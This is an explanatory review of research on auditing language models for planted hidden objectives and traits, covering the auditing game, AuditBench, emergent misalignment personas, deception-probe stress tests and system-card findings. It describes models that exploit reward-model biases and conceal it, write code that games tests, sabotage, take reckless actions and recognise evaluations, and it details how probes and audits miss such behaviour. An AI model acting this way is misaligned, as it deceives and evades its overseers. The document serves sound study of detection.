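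Language models also produce many of the labels. In Han and colleagues' work, GPT-4o-mini both sorted the answers used to build the vectors and judged the steered answers to dilemmas. If it labels a worried tone as security, the vector will encode worry and the steered answers will still score well. Han and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing its labels with human ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the labels from three newer models broadly matched their probes' results on which values the event descriptions contained. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models trained on similar text may make the same labelling errors.

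All the studies of activations use open models with at most about 32 billion parameters, because researchers outside the large companies can't access the internals of the leading models. The match with Schwartz's circle improved with size in two model families. Results from small models may therefore understate how well larger ones organise values, and they don't show whether larger models act on those values.

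None of these studies computes a TCAV score for a value or traces a circuit from a situation to a choice between values. Xu and colleagues cite concept activation vectors as the inspiration for their directions but use them only for steering. How a network weighs honesty against profit, for example, is still unknown, even in the small models that researchers can fully inspect.

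## What has been found about hidden objectives and character traits

Researchers can test a method properly when they already know what a model has learned to pursue. Several groups have therefore deliberately trained objectives or traits into models and checked which methods find them. In other cases, training changed a model's character unexpectedly, and researchers later worked out the cause.

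### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known test is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The model learned to do this and to conceal it.

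Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model, and their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describes three stages of training. The model first trained on fictional documents about 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It was then rewarded for exploiting all but five of them. Finally, it learned to resist questions designed to make it confess. The model began to exploit the five omitted biases too. It had evidently learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, which is closer to a held value than a list of separate habits would be.

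Three of the four teams found the objective. The tools included SAEs, and the SAE used in the audit was trained on data that contained the fictional documents. Unusual prompts also revealed the objective. The model mentioned the biases in 1.2% of samples when it had to write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about an assistant with strange habits. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of at least one mention.

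Semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, also worked well. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. But this approach had an advantage in the game, because the data contained documents that described the biases outright. If a purchasing agent had learned greed from thousands of slightly selfish decisions, no single document would reveal it. An outside auditor may also lack access to the data.

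In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), language-model agents played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

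In the rebuilt model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, neither kind of unusual prompt revealed the objective after the final stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 SAE latents that were most active on the token introducing the assistant's turn. One of them was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The SAE came from the original Llama model and had not been trained on the fictional documents. In the original model, however, the latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor relying on its usual label could easily have overlooked it. Nobody tested whether the latent would have led a team to the objective.

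### How one objective produces several behaviours

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how the objective in Marks's model affects its answers. They trained their transcoder on ordinary text and the fictional documents, but not on conversations. In the training text, one latent was active almost only where a document discussed the biases. But it was also active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic. When they presented the same questions without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The biases had apparently become part of the assistant character the model plays.

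The graphs connected this latent and several related ones to particular behaviours. The model often ended a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, and suppressing the bias latents lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. After listing law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%, and suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0% respectively. Training had never rewarded the extra verse or the emergency advice, so shared latents helped to produce behaviours the model had inferred from the documents.

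When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but here the strongest routes to the answer bypassed the bias latents. Training seems to have created a direct tendency to mention chocolate, in addition to the general strategy. Suppressing the bias latents still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both the tendency and the strategy contributed.

This work comes closer to tracing how a model's priority affects its behaviour than the studies of human values do, because it connects one objective to several actions. But the researchers knew the objective beforehand and had trained their transcoder on documents that named it. A priority that a model acquires gradually, with no text describing it, may not have a latent that is so easy to recognise.

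### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing on one planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and opposing AI regulation. Half the models were trained on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it.

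All the models then received either a milder or stronger form of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger form reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% in models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target and usually had one other tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. Each figure in the table is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

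| Addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three prompting techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
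| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. They helped only when a second model wrote many different prompts for them, because the agent rarely used the techniques well on its own. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent didn't try it.

The five tools that use activations gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs provided little benefit overall. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent followed these false leads.

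SAEs helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents pointed to AI governance. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

Another model secretly wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed relevant evidence, latents for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have used that evidence, so the results depend on both what the tools revealed and how well this agent used them.

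Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that brief training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops throughout training. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, so the success rate of an audit depends strongly on how researchers plant the behaviour. The original auditing game also used fictional documents to introduce the objective, which is a reason to be careful about its results.

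### The "toxic persona" behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

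*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after this training. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from ordinary training text. They measured how active each latent was on 44 test questions before and after the retraining, and selected the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most. By steering with each of these, they narrowed the list to ten that could both make the original GPT-4o misbehave and reduce misbehaviour in the retrained models.

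The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it and who also behave badly in other ways.

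Some evidence for this explanation doesn't depend on the SAE. Reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or another persona. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a latent for satire did increase factual errors. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any retrained model, so the persona is only part of the explanation.

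Changes in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. A better test used mixtures of good and bad training data. The latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although misbehaviour appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

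The latent could therefore give an early warning, at least for this kind of problem. Wang and colleagues say their task was fairly easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it readily and were comparing models separated by only a short period of training. When they ranked the latents using the training examples instead of the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. However, they needed to know the misbehaviour to test which latents caused it.

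Outside researchers have since found similar results in open models, which anyone can inspect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models before and after harmful training. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering single latents made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for text related to these latents found stories of villains and domination.

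This fits the idea that the personas come from ordinary training text, but a latent that responds to villains will match such stories whatever caused the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the order of events more directly. It extracted the persona directions before any harmful training, then tested whether they mattered afterwards, using random directions as controls.

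A model that behaves like a villain on unrelated questions, without being asked to, meets part of the definition of a held value. But this change in character was easy to reverse, so it was not firmly established. In the OpenAI study, training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment caused by insecure code.

### Naming a trait or searching for one

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to watch for such changes when someone can name the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure produces contrasting examples, and the difference in their mean activations gives the vector. Developers can then monitor the trait through the activations or subtract the vector to suppress it.

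Suppose replies without a trait average 0 along its vector and replies with it average 2. If a model's replies average 0.2 before fine-tuning and 1.0 afterwards, the shift is 40% of the gap between the two groups. This suggests that the trait has become stronger, but developers should confirm it by testing the model's behaviour.

Predicting the change before training is harder. A developer could compare the proposed training answers with the model's current answers along the vector. Comparing the training answers only with each other can mislead, as it did in the failed prediction about Olmo's safety.

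Someone worried about malice could have built a persona vector for it without an SAE, but they would have been less likely to think of building one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues say SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler representation engineering did, because the latents immediately gave them hypotheses to test.

The poor results for SAEs in AuditBench are consistent with this. The AuditBench agent saw the latents that were active in the finished model on 50 general prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues compared activity before and after training. The comparison leaves only the latents that changed, which probably makes the search much easier. But it requires a copy of the model from before training, which an outside auditor may not have.

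Opinions also differ on how much finding unexpected problems matters. Marks estimates that finding them accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He attributes more of it to controlling a model's reasoning in ways that researchers know about but can't isolate with examples, such as whether it tells people the truth or what they believe.

### What deception probes detect

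A deception probe might respond to lying, to talk about lying, or to something that often accompanies lying. The lie detector that Zou and colleagues built in 2023 responded even when a model was only discussing the consequences of a lie. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed probes to detect deceptive behaviour more broadly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing truth and deception probes, including work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

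The researchers asked three open models to play characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models answered factual questions both in character and as ordinary assistants, and there were 8,916 responses after checking. All the models gave the correct answers as assistants, so the mistakes in character didn't come from ignorance.

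In the original data, false answers always follow a prompt to play a character and true answers never do, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, many probes failed to tell true answers from false ones.

This is a failure only if the probe is supposed to detect falsehoods. A model playing a flat-earther because the user asked it to isn't deceiving anyone in the usual sense. von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, because a false answer can harm a user whatever the reason for it. Detecting an intention to deceive would require a different definition and different examples.

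Their other tests are harder to dismiss. Each one reverses a pattern that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones. The researchers showed them examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely to come next.
- **The character's beliefs.** A prompt describes a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say so. The true answer then contradicts the character's belief.
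- **Compliance.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. Many correlated strongly with how likely an answer was or whether it followed instructions. A probe that relies on instruction-following could miss a purchasing agent that lies to a client because its employer told it to, and could raise a false alarm when an agent refuses to lie.

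The researchers also trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including true and false answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests and did best overall on the role-play data. Its training examples directly addressed the problem in the compliance test, so its success there is unsurprising, but they did not specifically address the problems in the other two. The improvement came from better examples rather than a more complicated probe. These are tests of factual falsehood, so they don't show that the probe could detect an agent that misleads a client using only true statements.

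### Internal examination in system cards

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. System cards are the main source of information about the internals of the leading commercial models, so claims about those internals come from the developers. Outside checks mostly concern behaviour.

A model may behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes probing for this recognition and suppressing it while the model worked through test scenarios. Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It reports modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

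Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may use the same suspicion to recognise misuse in real conversations. In the second case, suppressing the suspicion would damage a useful safeguard and make the model look worse than it is. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. He also notes that steering made the model mention being tested less often, but less clearly reduced its unstated awareness. The experiment may therefore not have shown how the model would behave with no suspicion at all.

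Anthropic used SAEs to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online summary *Section 4b*, an automated system sampled transcripts during post-training and checked them for latents related to cheating on rewards, deception, test recognition and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, lists other latents with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels need the same caution as any other latent's.

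In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If this is right, the model has the relevant value concept, but in these cases the concept doesn't prevent the action. A failure to recognise the problem therefore wouldn't fully explain the behaviour. The finding doesn't show that the model wants to break rules or explain why the user's goal takes priority.

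Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 doesn't always mention when it recognises a test, so counting such remarks underestimates how often it does. Behavioural measures can also disagree with each other. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), a commentary on the next-to-latest generation of Opus, notes that Anthropic found more remarks about being tested in Opus 4.8 than in recent models. Data from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, pointed the other way, but Anthropic believes the Petri result is wrong.

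In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also acknowledges that models recognizing tests limits what its alignment evaluations can show. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company has added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. This monitoring tracks what the model does in deployment, but it doesn't explain which priorities led to an action.

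Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation, found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Good behaviour in those samples is weaker evidence that the model holds a particular value, although it might have behaved the same way without suspecting a test. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026) argues that some behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment could instead be a warning sign.

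Anthropic has also tested its behavioural audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor using about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts, without any internal tools, correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated audit alone had flagged only one saboteur, because averages and summaries obscured the clearest examples.

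The researchers had not trained the saboteur models to hide their behaviour or recognise tests, and one model wrote in its reasoning that its goal was sabotage. The result is good evidence that a behavioural audit can catch a model that misbehaves openly, but little evidence that it can catch one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. A useful next experiment would plant the same objective in a model that recognises tests, then check whether auditors find the objective more often when they can access the model's activations.
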